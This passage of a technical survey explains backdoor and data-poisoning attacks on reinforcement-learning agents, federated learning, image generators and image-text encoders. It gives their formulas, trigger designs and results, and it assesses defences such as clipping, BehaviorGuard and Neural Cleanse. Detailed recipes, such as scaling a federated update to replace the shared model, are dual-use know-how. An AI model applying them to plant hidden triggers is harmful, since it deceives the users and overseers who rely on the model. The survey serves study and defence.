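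For example, suppose an untrained agent chooses evenly among the four actions in the game Breakout. If we ignore later rewards, the value of a triggered state is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times (-1) = -0.5$. The advantage is then 1.5 for the target action and −0.5 for each of the others, so training favours the target from the start.

### What TrojDRL achieved

Kiourti and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on agents playing six games: Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. Poisoning 20,000 of the 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough for the targeted attacks. When the trigger was present, the backdoored agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time.

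The researchers also measured how long an agent survived in Breakout, where the player loses a life by missing the ball. In the untargeted attack, the attacker substitutes random actions in triggered states and rewards them all, so the agent learns to act randomly when it sees the trigger.

| Agent | Average states before losing a life, with trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 723 | 613 |
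| Targeted attack, actions overridden | 24 | 660 |
| Targeted attack, actions left alone | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |

About 20 states pass between one hit of the ball and the next, so the backdoored agents typically missed the next ball or the one after it. The differences in the last column mean little, because the results varied by several hundred states between trials. The weaker attacker did about as well as the stronger one. The untargeted attack and attacks with smaller triggers needed more poisoning.

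Defences designed for classifiers had mixed results. Activation clustering failed, partly because 20,000 poisoned examples among 80 million were too few to form a cluster. Even when Kiourti and colleagues raised the poisoned share of the sample to 10%, the poisoned states fell into one of the clean clusters. The method assumes that a network chooses each label for one reason on clean inputs, but a game-playing agent may move left for several reasons. Spectral signatures ends with retraining on the cleaned data, and it is unclear how a defender would do this without correct labels or a trustworthy environment. Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the real trigger in the targeted attack on Breakout but failed on the untargeted one. The paper's conclusion that existing defences do not work on these agents is therefore a little too strong.

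### A trigger that appears once

The TrojDRL trigger has to stay on the screen for as long as the attacker wants the agent to misbehave. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) built an agent that changes its goal after seeing the trigger for a single step. The two papers appeared within about a month of each other, and each describes itself as the first of its kind.

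The agent crosses a grid with holes in it. The user wants it to reach the top right corner, and the attacker wants it to reach the top left. The agent sees only the squares around it, so it needs a memory. This comes from an LSTM, a type of network with internal cells that carry information from one step to the next. Yang and colleagues trained the agent on a mixture of normal runs and runs in which a trigger appears at a random step. Once the trigger appears, the agent earns rewards for reaching the attacker's corner.

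On a 15 by 15 grid with 15 holes, the backdoored agent reached the user's corner in 95.9% of trials without the trigger and the attacker's corner in 97.6% of trials with it. A clean agent reached the user's corner in 98.6%. The backdoor was less well hidden on grids unlike the 17 by 17 ones used in training. On a 27 by 27 grid with 27 holes, the backdoored agent reached the user's corner in only 79.5% of trials without the trigger, compared with 99.8% for the clean agent. On a 23 by 23 grid with no holes, it went to the attacker's corner every time, even without the trigger. That grid never varies, so the 1,000 trials repeated a single failure, but that failure shows how an ordinary sequence of observations can activate a backdoor by accident.

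The researchers traced the change of goal to a few memory cells, whose values shifted when the trigger appeared and then stayed shifted. When they changed these values by hand, the agent headed for the other corner but still avoided the holes. They suggest a defender could watch for such shifts, but note that a clean agent might also need long-lasting memory for some tasks.

### Triggers made by opponents and environments

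To use a patch on a screen as a trigger, an attacker must be able to edit what the agent sees, which is plausible for a video game but much less so for a car or a trading system. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, point out that an attacker can still influence what an agent sees by taking part in the same environment. An earlier attack on a traffic control system worked this way, using a car's acceleration or braking as the trigger.

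In BackdooRL, the trigger is an opponent standing still for a short time in a two-player game. The attacker first trains an agent to lose as quickly as possible by reversing the game's rewards and adding a penalty for every step. Next, the attacker writes a program that plays to win until the trigger appears and then switches to the losing agent. Finally, the attacker trains a single LSTM network to imitate recordings of this program. The user receives one network with no visible switch between the two behaviours. This attacker needs full control of training, much more than the weaker TrojDRL attacker has.

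| Game | Clean agent's win rate | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoid) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

The trigger lowered the win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, but the opponent did not always win more often as a result. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, the backdoored agent lost less often with the trigger than without it, because ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%. In Sumo, the backdoor lowered the win rate by about seven points even without the trigger. The attack used far more poison than TrojDRL. In the four-legged version of Run to Goal, the win rate on triggered games was still 44.2% at a 10% poisoning rate and fell to 26.0% at a 40% rate.

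Fine-tuning on 1,000 normal games helped only a little. Win rates with the trigger rose by 7 to 15 points in three games and fell by 5 in the humanoid Run to Goal. Further fine-tuning made almost no difference. Wang, Javed and colleagues suggest that the agent does not forget how to lose because normal games hardly ever contain the trigger. Fine-tuning can fail on image classifiers for a similar reason.

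*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) extends the idea to any opponent who knows about the backdoor. The attacker trains a small additional network that decides when to perform the trigger actions, weighing the expected gain against the time they take. The opponent can add this network to its existing policy, whatever that policy is.

A trigger can also occur naturally in the environment. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, trained an agent on a grid crossed by a river of lava, with three more lava squares nearby. When the extra squares formed a cross or a T with the river, they rewarded the agent only for stepping into one of the lava squares in that pattern. The trained agent reached its proper goal in 97 of 100 runs without the pattern and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 runs with it. The pattern is a normal arrangement of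 the game's pieces, so a defender looking for unnatural inputs would not find it. Ashcraft and Karra expect such triggers to be harder to detect, but they did not test any detectors.

### The guarantee behind SleeperNets

TrojDRL uses the same bonus and penalty in every state. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove in *SleeperNets* that for some tasks, fixed rewards cannot satisfy both of the attacker's aims, no matter how large the rewards are or how many states the attacker poisons. In one example, another action leads to more reward later, so the agent ignores the trigger. In the other, the agent learns to take a slower route to collect more bonuses on the way, which harms clean performance.

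Their solution is to adjust the reward to the situation. In a triggered state, the attacker sets it to

$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^{+}] - \gamma V(s')$$

The first term is 1 if the agent takes the target action $a^{+}$ and 0 otherwise. $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An action's value is its reward plus $\gamma V(s')$, so the two value terms cancel. The target action is therefore worth 1 and every other action 0, whatever happens next.

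Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target action leads to a state worth 5, and another action leads to a state worth 10. With fixed rewards, the target action is worth $1 + 4.5 = 5.5$ and the other action is worth $-1 + 9 = 8$, so the agent prefers the other action. With the adjusted reward, the target action is worth $1 - 4.5 + 4.5 = 1$ and the other action is worth $0 - 9 + 9 = 0$.

A similar correction to the step before a triggered state stops the poison from changing the value of ordinary states. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for the altered task always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and is also optimal for the original task in all other states.

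This guarantees success "in the limit", when the learning algorithm finds the best policy, which real training may not do. The proof also assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the current value of every state. In practice, the attacker estimates these values by waiting until an episode ends and adding up the rewards that followed each step, which requires access to the machine where the training happens.

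The experiments support the theory fairly well. Rathbun and colleagues compared their attack with a version of TrojDRL that leaves the agent's actions alone:

| Task | SleeperNets, attack success | TrojDRL, attack success | TrojDRL, clean return kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Qbert | 100% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
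| Car Racing | 100% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Highway Merge | 100% | 57.2% | 91.4% |

SleeperNets kept at least 96.5% of the clean return (the total reward of an agent trained without poison) in every task. The comparison also shows that Atari games are easy targets, and the success of TrojDRL's weaker attacker there did not carry over to simulated driving. The main weakness of SleeperNets is that its altered rewards can become very large, so a victim who looks for outliers might notice them.

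An attack's success also depends on the choice of trigger and on when the poisoning starts. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied which part of the observation the trigger changed and what value it took, and found that some combinations failed completely. When they poisoned a simulated hopping robot from the start of training, the attack succeeded quickly but the robot never learned to hop. Their method waits until normal performance levels off before adding poison, and it reached success rates of 97% to 99.9% on four tasks, including the hopping robot.

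### World models

Some agents choose their actions using a world model, the part of the agent that learns to predict what will happen next. Training one is expensive, so developers may want to download one that somebody else has trained. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who publishes a backdoored world model and leaves the part of the agent that makes decisions unchanged.

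The attacker starts with a clean agent, freezes its decision module, and trains the world model further until its output leads the frozen module to choose the target action whenever the trigger is visible. A second term in the training objective keeps decisions the same when no trigger has appeared, and a third extends the effect to the steps after the trigger disappears. The trigger is a magenta ball placed in the scene. Huang and colleagues call it a physical trigger because nobody edits the camera image, but they tested it only in simulation.

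The metric was the distance between the agent's action and the target action, with 0 meaning an exact match. On one set of control tasks, the agent R2-Dreamer scored 0.026 while the ball was visible and 0.033 after it had gone, compared with about 0.95 for a clean agent. For TD-MPC2, an agent that plans afresh at each step, the distance was 0.217 with the ball in view but rose to 0.866 afterwards, almost the same as a clean agent's 0.880. The claim that the behaviour persists therefore holds much better for agents with a recurrent memory than for this planner. Each result comes from only ten episodes per task.

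Adapted versions of three defences did not remove the backdoor on the one task tested. Fine-pruning mostly stopped the effect from lasting after the ball disappeared, but the agent still followed the attacker while the ball was visible. Neural Cleanse changed almost nothing. SHINE, a method designed for reinforcement learning, cut the clean return by a third and left the attack as strong as before.

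### Defences that work while the agent runs

Two defences from 2026 try to stop a backdoor during use, without retraining the agent. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, start from the observation that a backdoor changes an agent's action probabilities slightly even when there is no trigger. An agent can have a normal score and still differ from a clean one in this respect. At each step $t$, the method computes

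$$\mathrm{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the score stays unusually high for several steps, the method sometimes replaces the agent's action with the one that was most common at that point in clean runs.

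In Breakout, triggers reduced the average score of backdoored agents from 445 to 33, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 518. In You Shall Not Pass, BehaviorGuard raised the win rate under attack from 18.3% to 47.8%, close to the normal 48.7%. It also worked in a cooperative game, where a trigger had cut the team's win rate from 99.1% to 21.9%. The whole procedure took 35 minutes in the single-agent tests, while SHINE took almost seven hours.

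These are good results, but the method needs a record of clean behaviour, which may be hard to obtain for a user who has only downloaded a suspect agent. The replacement action also depends on the time step rather than the agent's current observation, so it may suit repetitive games better than varied ones. Yu and colleagues tested an attack with limits on the altered rewards, but not one that trains the agent to keep its drift score low.

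*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the trigger instead. It uses tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves, to find opponent behaviour that makes the agent do badly. If an opponent later behaves similarly, the method plans a safer response. It raised win rates from 35% to 53% in humanoid games. The method needs a simulator but no access to the agent's weights. Because it counts any sequence that leads to a low reward as a trigger, it could flag an ordinary weakness in a clean agent.

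### Replacing a shared model

Shen, Tople and Saxena poisoned a jointly trained system in 2016, a year before BadNets, but their attack caused errors on ordinary inputs. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed how one participant could install a backdoor without causing such errors.

In each round, the server sends the current model $G^t$ to $m$ participants, chosen at random from $n$. Participant $i$ trains it on private data and returns a local model $L_i^{t+1}$. The server then computes

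$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate set by the server. Each participant's change counts for only $\eta/n$ of its size. An attacker who trains a backdoored model $X$ and submits it as it is will hardly move the shared model, and later rounds will soon undo the effect.

The attacker wants the new shared model to be $X$. Setting $G^{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's own submission gives

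$$\tilde{L}_m^{t+1} = \frac{n}{\eta}X - \Big(\frac{n}{\eta}-1\Big)G^t - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\big(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\big)$$

The attacker cannot see the last sum, which is the total of the honest changes. Once the shared model has nearly finished learning, however, these changes point in different directions and roughly cancel out. Dropping them leaves

$$\tilde{L}_m^{t+1} \approx \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-G^t) + G^t$$

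The attacker therefore multiplies the intended change by $n/\eta$, and the averaging divides it by the same amount.

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 2.0, and let $n = 10$, $\eta = 1$ and $m = 5$. The attacker wants the weight to be 2.5. Four honest participants return changes of +0.1, −0.1, +0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 0.1 and move the weight by 0.01. If the attacker submits 2.5, the change of 0.5 shrinks to 0.05 and the new weight is 2.06. If the attacker multiplies the change by 10 and submits 7.0, the new weight is 2.51.

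### How many participants and rounds it took

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on two tasks. The first was image classification with CIFAR-10, with 100 participants, 10 of whom took part in each round. The second was predicting the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. The scaling factor was about 100 in both tasks.

The triggers were ordinary features of the input, so nobody had to modify the input when using the model. The image classifier was meant to label green cars, cars with racing stripes or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. The word predictor was meant to complete phrases with chosen words, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

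One participant could install the backdoor in one round. The shared model's accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100%, while its accuracy on the main task did not change. The backdoor then faded gradually over the remaining 95 rounds of the experiment, at a speed that depended on the trigger. Even a weak backdoor, which made the model complete "like driving" with "Jeep", lasted for more than 20 rounds. An attacker who only poisoned one participant's data, without scaling, could not install the backdoor in a single round.

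Attackers who control more participants get more chances to take part in training. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the participants did as well as data poisoning with 20%. On the Reddit task, model replacement with 0.01% of the participants, or about eight people, achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many participants data poisoning would need to match this, with 400 in the introduction and 2.5%, which would be about 2,000, in the results.

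The image results also rest on very few photographs. For each trigger, the researchers held back three images and made 1,000 test images from them by rotating and cropping. The results show that the backdoor survives rotation and cropping, but they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to other cars.

### Clipping, robust averaging and noise

To defend against backdoors by rejecting suspiciously large changes, the server must be able to inspect each participant's update. Federated learning often prevents this by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the combined result, because individual updates can reveal private data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that even when the server can inspect updates, an attacker could train the backdoored model to look like the honest ones, which already differ a great deal from one another.

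Clipping limits the size of every change. If a participant's change is larger than a bound $S$, it shrinks to $S$:

$$L_i^{t+1}-G^t \;\longrightarrow\; \big(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\big)\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{S}{\|L_i^{t+1}-G^t\|}\Big)$$

In the one-weight example, a bound of 0.5 would cut the attacker's change from 5.0 to 0.5 and leave the honest participants' changes alone. The weight would end at 2.06, as if the attacker had not scaled its change. Adding random noise to the average can then hide the small remaining effect.

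Researchers disagreed about how well this defense works. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun et al., 2019) argued that clipping with a little noise weakens the attacks with little loss of performance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that some backdoors still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round, or 50 out of 1,000. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also made the model much worse at its main task. These findings are partly compatible, because clipping limits each participant's influence, so an attacker must control many of them.

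Other defences replace the average with methods less sensitive to outliers. Taking the median of each weight blocks model replacement, but it lowered accuracy on the Reddit task from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. Krum keeps only the submission closest to its neighbours. This made the attack easier, because honest submissions are widely scattered and the attacker can submit a model very near the current one. Krum then adopts that model whole, so the attacker doesn't need to scale it.

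### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Hongyi Wang and colleagues gave a more general reason to doubt these defences. They considered backdoors triggered by inputs that look ordinary but rarely occur in anyone's data. Honest participants' updates therefore do little to correct the model's behaviour on these inputs, so the attacker can succeed with smaller changes, which clipping is less likely to stop.

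Their theorem connects backdoors with adversarial examples. If a small change to an input can make a network fail, then under certain conditions a small change to its weights can make it fail on the original input. A network that was safe from all such backdoors would also have to be safe from adversarial examples, and nobody knew how to build one. They also proved that checking a network for backdoors is, in general, computationally intractable. Both are worst-case results. The theorem shows that a suitable change to the weights exists, but not that an attacker who controls a few participants can find it and make it survive the averaging.

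The earlier experiments fit the argument about rare inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, and suggested that green cars are closer to the data honest participants already have. They also found that making the model predict "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" required a change of size 53.3, but replacing "is" with the much rarer word "tastes" reduced this to 26.7.

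### How realistic is the attacker?

The one-round attack requires the attacker to control a participant's software and the server to accept a change many times larger than usual. The shared model should also be close to the end of its training, because backdoors that the researchers inserted in very early rounds soon disappeared. The attacker does not need to know $n/\eta$ exactly, because smaller factors also worked and an attacker can find a suitable one by trial and error.

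The attacker must also wait for the server to select them. On the Reddit task, each participant had about a 1 in 833 chance of being selected in a given round, so eight attackers could together expect to take part about once in 104 rounds. In a system with 100 million phones and 1,000 participants per round, someone with a single phone would wait 100,000 rounds on average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that models in use keep training, which gives an attacker many chances, and that a security hole is dangerous even if attackers can exploit it only occasionally. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who has infected thousands of phones, but much less convincing for one who has a single device when the server clips updates.

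Attackers in the reinforcement learning and federated learning experiments have more control over training than someone who only posts captioned pictures on the web. TrojDRL and SleeperNets alter rewards during training. In federated learning, the attacker is one contributor among many, but chooses how to train its own copy of the model and submits the resulting weights. The very low poisoning rates and participant counts in these experiments are therefore not estimates of how much data an outsider would need to poison an image generator.

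## Experiments on generators without prompts and on image-text encoders

Because a generator outputs an image instead of a label, the attacker can aim for one fixed picture, any picture of a certain kind, or a different mix of pictures, such as faces of women only. Researchers first tried these attacks on generators that take no prompt. Most of these models take only random noise as input, so the attacker has to put the trigger in the noise.

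Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, restated the attacker's two aims for such generators. The backdoored generator $\tilde{G}$ turns noise $z$ into an image, and the attacker wants

$$\tilde{G}(z)\sim P_{\text{data}}\ \text{ for } z\sim P_{\text{sample}}, \qquad \tilde{G}(z)\sim P_{\text{target}}\ \text{ for } z\sim P_{\text{trigger}}$$

Here $\sim$ means "has the distribution". The four distributions are $P_{\text{sample}}$ for the noise that the software normally draws, $P_{\text{data}}$ for ordinary images, $P_{\text{trigger}}$ for the marked noise and $P_{\text{target}}$ for the images that the attacker wants.

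These generators always turn the same noise into the same image, so an attacker who wants several different pictures needs at least one trigger for each. Noise very close to the trigger also gives an image close to the target, so a user may see the target by accident if normal noise can come near the trigger. The chance of this can be negligible, as in an example from Rawat and colleagues where the target appears whenever all 128 numbers in the noise are positive, which happens once in $2^{128}$ draws.

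The type of target determines how researchers measure success. For a single picture, they use the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixels of the generated image and the target, which is 0 for an exact copy. For a class of pictures, they need a classifier to check whether the generated image belongs to the class, and for a whole distribution they can use FID. Results on these three measures are not comparable.

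A trigger in the noise is harder to use than one in a prompt, because software draws the noise and users rarely see it. Rawat and colleagues suggest that an attacker could publish example code that fixes the random seed. They also argue that a company would have to withdraw a generator once it learned that some input produces illegal images, even if nobody had used that input.

### Autoencoders and GANs

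*BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first attacks of this kind. It began with autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Because the input is an image, the trigger could be a coloured square in a corner, much as in BadNets. In one version, the backdoored model was trained to return an inverted copy of any image with the square. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, its mean squared error was 0.0036 on triggered images and 0.0031 on clean ones. The clean error was only about 0.0004 higher than an unaltered autoencoder's.

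They then attacked GANs (generative adversarial networks), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns noise into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator. Salem and colleagues added a second discriminator, trained on real images from the target distribution, and had the generator maximise

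$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(\tilde{G}(z))\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_{\text{bd}}(\tilde{G}(z_{\text{bd}}))\big]$$

where $D$ judges the images from clean noise $z$ and $D_{\text{bd}}$ those from marked noise $z_{\text{bd}}$. To mark the noise, they set its last number to −100. Normal noise hardly ever contains a number beyond 5 in either direction, so nobody would activate this backdoor by chance.

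In the main tests, the target was part of the ordinary output, such as the digits 0 to 4 or female faces. FID on clean noise worsened by 0.8% for handwritten digits and improved slightly for the two photograph collections. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 photographs could also contain a hidden second generator of handwritten digits, which raised FID on clean noise by 1.6%. Rawat and colleagues later repeated the attack on a different GAN, and FID on MNIST rose more, from 7.7 to 9.7.

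This attacker has to train the GAN from scratch. Rawat and colleagues wanted an easier attack and first tried ordinary data poisoning, adding copies of the target to the training images. A GAN trained on this mixture learns to produce the target occasionally, regardless of the input noise, because nothing in the data connects the target to a trigger. At least 10% of the training images had to be poisoned before the target looked right, and at that level the attack was easy to notice and training was unstable.

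Their more successful method starts from a finished clean generator $G^*$ and retrains a copy of it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big\|\tilde{G}(z)-G^*(z)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big\|\tilde{G}(z_{\text{trigger}})-x_{\text{target}}\big\|^2$$

The first term keeps the copy close to the original on normal noise, and the second makes it produce the target image $x_{\text{target}}$ from the chosen noise $z_{\text{trigger}}$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. The attacker needs no training data. In a variant, the attacker keeps the original weights fixed and trains only newly added neurons.

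Rawat and colleagues used the variant on StyleGAN, a large generator of realistic faces that took about 41 days to train on one graphics processor. Adding a backdoor that produced a stop sign took less than one day. The backdoor changed pixel values in ordinary faces by about 2% on average, but it also made the model 18% larger, which a careful user could notice. On smaller GANs, they generated a million images from each backdoored model. With both methods, the image nearest to the target was about as far from it as the nearest image from a clean model.

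### Marking the noise in a diffusion model

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced the BadDiffusion attack in December 2022. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) presented a similar attack three months later. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) treats the two as concurrent.

An attacker cannot simply transfer the GAN method, as Chen, Song and Li explain. A GAN turns noise into an image in one pass, so the attacker can specify which noise should give which image. A diffusion model learns only to predict the noise in a partly noisy image, and training never pairs a particular starting noise with a finished picture. Both attacks therefore change how the training images become noise. For poisoned examples, the noisy image at step $t$ is

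$$x'_t=\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;x'_0+u_t\,r+v_t\,\epsilon$$

where $x'_0$ is the target, $r$ is an image containing the trigger and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The clean process has no term with $r$. The attacks differ in the two multipliers:

| Attack | Share of the trigger image, $u_t$ | Share of the noise, $v_t$ | Result at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | $1-\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ | $\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$ | trigger image plus full noise |
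| TrojDiff | $(1-\gamma)\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$ | $\gamma\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$ | blend of trigger image and noise |

At the start of the process, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is close to 1 and $x'_t$ is almost exactly the target. As $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls, the target fades and the trigger appears. For example, when $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ is 0.5, BadDiffusion mixes half the target with half the trigger image and adds noise of strength 0.87. At the end, only the trigger and noise remain.

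Training teaches the model to reverse this. In BadDiffusion, the denoiser learns to predict the noise plus a multiple of $r$, so each generation step removes a little of the trigger along with the noise. The model therefore arrives at the target when it starts from marked noise. It still makes ordinary pictures from ordinary noise because the rest of the training data went through the normal process.

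### BadDiffusion's results

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned two diffusion models released by Google. One generates CIFAR-10 images, and the other generates faces and was trained on the high-resolution CelebA-HQ collection. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, they varied the poisoning rate for ten combinations of trigger and target. The table shows the results for one combination, with a grey box as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target. SSIM measures visual similarity and equals 1 for identical images.

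| Poisoning rate | FID on clean noise | MSE from the target | SSIM with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.83 | 0.241 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 8.89 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

They conclude that a 5% rate is enough in most settings, but their own figures only partly support this. At 5%, the SSIM was between 0.27 and 0.65 across the ten combinations, so the model produced the target only partially or only some of the time. At 10%, it was between 0.92 and 0.99. A 5% rate did give almost perfect copies of the target when they trained the model from scratch for much longer, but the FID on clean noise was then about 18.

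The backdoored models had also received extra training, so their lower FID does not mean that the backdoor improved them. The paper reports a FID of about 28.59 for a clean model with the same extra training and calls this better than 14.83, which cannot be right because a lower FID is better. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra training alone.

For faces, the trigger was a pair of glasses and the target was a picture of a cat. A 20% poisoning rate lowered the MSE from 0.385 to 0.003. A 30% rate lowered it to 0.0003 and gave a slightly better FID than the original model's.

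The poisoning rate here is the share of training images that go through the altered noise process. Someone who only uploads images cannot change that process.

### TrojDiff's three kinds of target

Chen, Song and Li tested backdoors that made the model produce a class of images it already generates, a class absent from its original training data, or a single image. The trigger was either a Hello Kitty image blended into the noise or a white square in one corner. The table shows results averaged over both triggers.

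| Target | Measure | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class (horses; smiling faces with heavy makeup and open mouths) | attack success rate | 84.70% | 94.65% |
| New class (handwritten 8) | attack success rate | 99.55% | 99.45% |
| One picture (Mickey Mouse) | MSE | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

On clean noise, the average FID on CIFAR-10 was at most 4.80, compared with 4.60 for a clean model given the same extra training. This baseline makes the comparison fairer than BadDiffusion's.

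The success rates were measured with an imperfect classifier. It recognised only 90% of real horse photographs, about five points more than the attack's average success rate of 84.70% and almost the same as the 90.10% reached with the Hello Kitty trigger alone. For the handwritten 8, the classifier was too permissive. With a faster generation method on CIFAR-10, it classified 98.15% of the images as 8s, but only 64.95% fell within the range of real training examples on a second measure, compared with 77% of real 8s that the model had not seen.

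The trigger also needs some randomness. When Chen, Song and Li made the white square solid, the second measure for the handwritten 8 fell from 75.3% to 40.1%, and a grey patch remained in the corner of the images. The model could not turn constant pixels into pixels that varied from one digit to the next.

This attacker controls both training and image generation, activating the backdoor with a modified generation procedure that accounts for the trigger at each step. The main results therefore do not show what noise containing the trigger would produce in a user's unmodified software.

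### VillanDiffusion and triggers in captions

BadDiffusion does not change the generation procedure, or sampler, but it works well only with the original sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step. Most people use faster samplers, many of which add no fresh noise. When Chou and colleagues tried three faster samplers on a model with a stop-sign trigger, the MSE rose from 0.009 to about 0.13, close to the 0.148 of a clean model.

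The same three researchers found the reason and a remedy in a later paper, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*. To remove the trigger, the denoiser has to add a correction to its noise prediction, and the size of this correction is proportional to

$$\frac{2}{1+\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is 1 for samplers that add fresh noise and 0 for those that add none. The second kind needs a correction twice as large. BadDiffusion trains the model for $\zeta=1$, so with a faster sampler the correction is only half of what it should be.

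VillanDiffusion lets the attacker choose $\zeta$ and allows other schedules for adding noise, with BadDiffusion as a special case. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a similar general formula to describe three attacks, including VillanDiffusion. On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of about 10% was enough for VillanDiffusion to work with seven samplers. On faces, 20% was enough, but FID rose by between 25% and 85%, which might well put off a user who compared the model with a clean one. The attacker must also guess which kind of sampler the victim will use, because $\zeta$ is fixed during training.

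Chou and colleagues then moved the trigger from the noise to the caption. They added one of ten trigger words or symbols to the captions and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an adapter, leaving the text encoder unchanged. They present this as the first prompt-triggered backdoor in a text-to-image model that does not alter the text encoder, though BadT2I, an attack by Zhai and colleagues, also targeted the denoiser in 2023.

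A caption trigger does not require changing the noise process. The backdoor part of the training objective is the normal denoising loss, computed on the target image and a caption that contains the trigger. Chou and colleagues write in their introduction that traditional data poisoning does not work on diffusion models, but this objective suggests that the claim applies only to triggers in the noise. The model can learn to associate a caption with the target, and someone who only supplies data can write captions. The experiment does not show that a small number of such pairs would be enough, because every clean example had a poisoned counterpart with equal weight.

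The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of trigger. The invented word "mignneko" worked well on both a dataset of faces and a dataset of 833 Pokémon pictures. The word "anonymous" worked on the faces but not on the Pokémon, where adding it to a caption hardly changed the text encoder's output. The denoiser then receives almost the same vectors with and without the trigger, so it tends to generate the target for clean captions too.

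### Poisoning image-text encoders

Other studies examined encoders, which turn images or text into vectors for other systems to use. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Contrastive learning trains them together by moving the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. An attacker has no class labels to falsify but can choose the captions.

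*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) showed that an attacker can backdoor an image-text encoder by adding images that contain a trigger to its training data, with captions that describe the target. Training moves the vectors of these images towards that of the target's text, and the encoder learns to do the same for any image with the trigger. Earlier poisoning attacks usually had to get bad examples into a dataset that someone had checked, but models like CLIP learn from uncurated web data, which largely removes this obstacle.

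The attack needed less than 0.1% of the training data, according to the review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026). This is about a hundredth of the rate BadDiffusion needed, and the attacker has no control over training. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, so 0.1% would still be 400,000 pairs.

In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) instead altered an image encoder that had already been trained. They tested the attack on encoders published by Google and OpenAI, including CLIP's. Classifiers built on the altered encoder for several tasks all inherited the backdoor and kept their accuracy on clean images.

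### How one encoder affects many systems

Suppose that several systems $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ all use the same encoder $E$. The attacker alters $E$ so that any image $x$ with the trigger $\tau$ gets nearly the same vector as a chosen example $x^*$. Then

$$E(x\oplus\tau)\approx E(x^*)\quad\Rightarrow\quad f_i\big(E(x\oplus\tau)\big)\approx f_i\big(E(x^*)\big)\ \text{ for every } i$$

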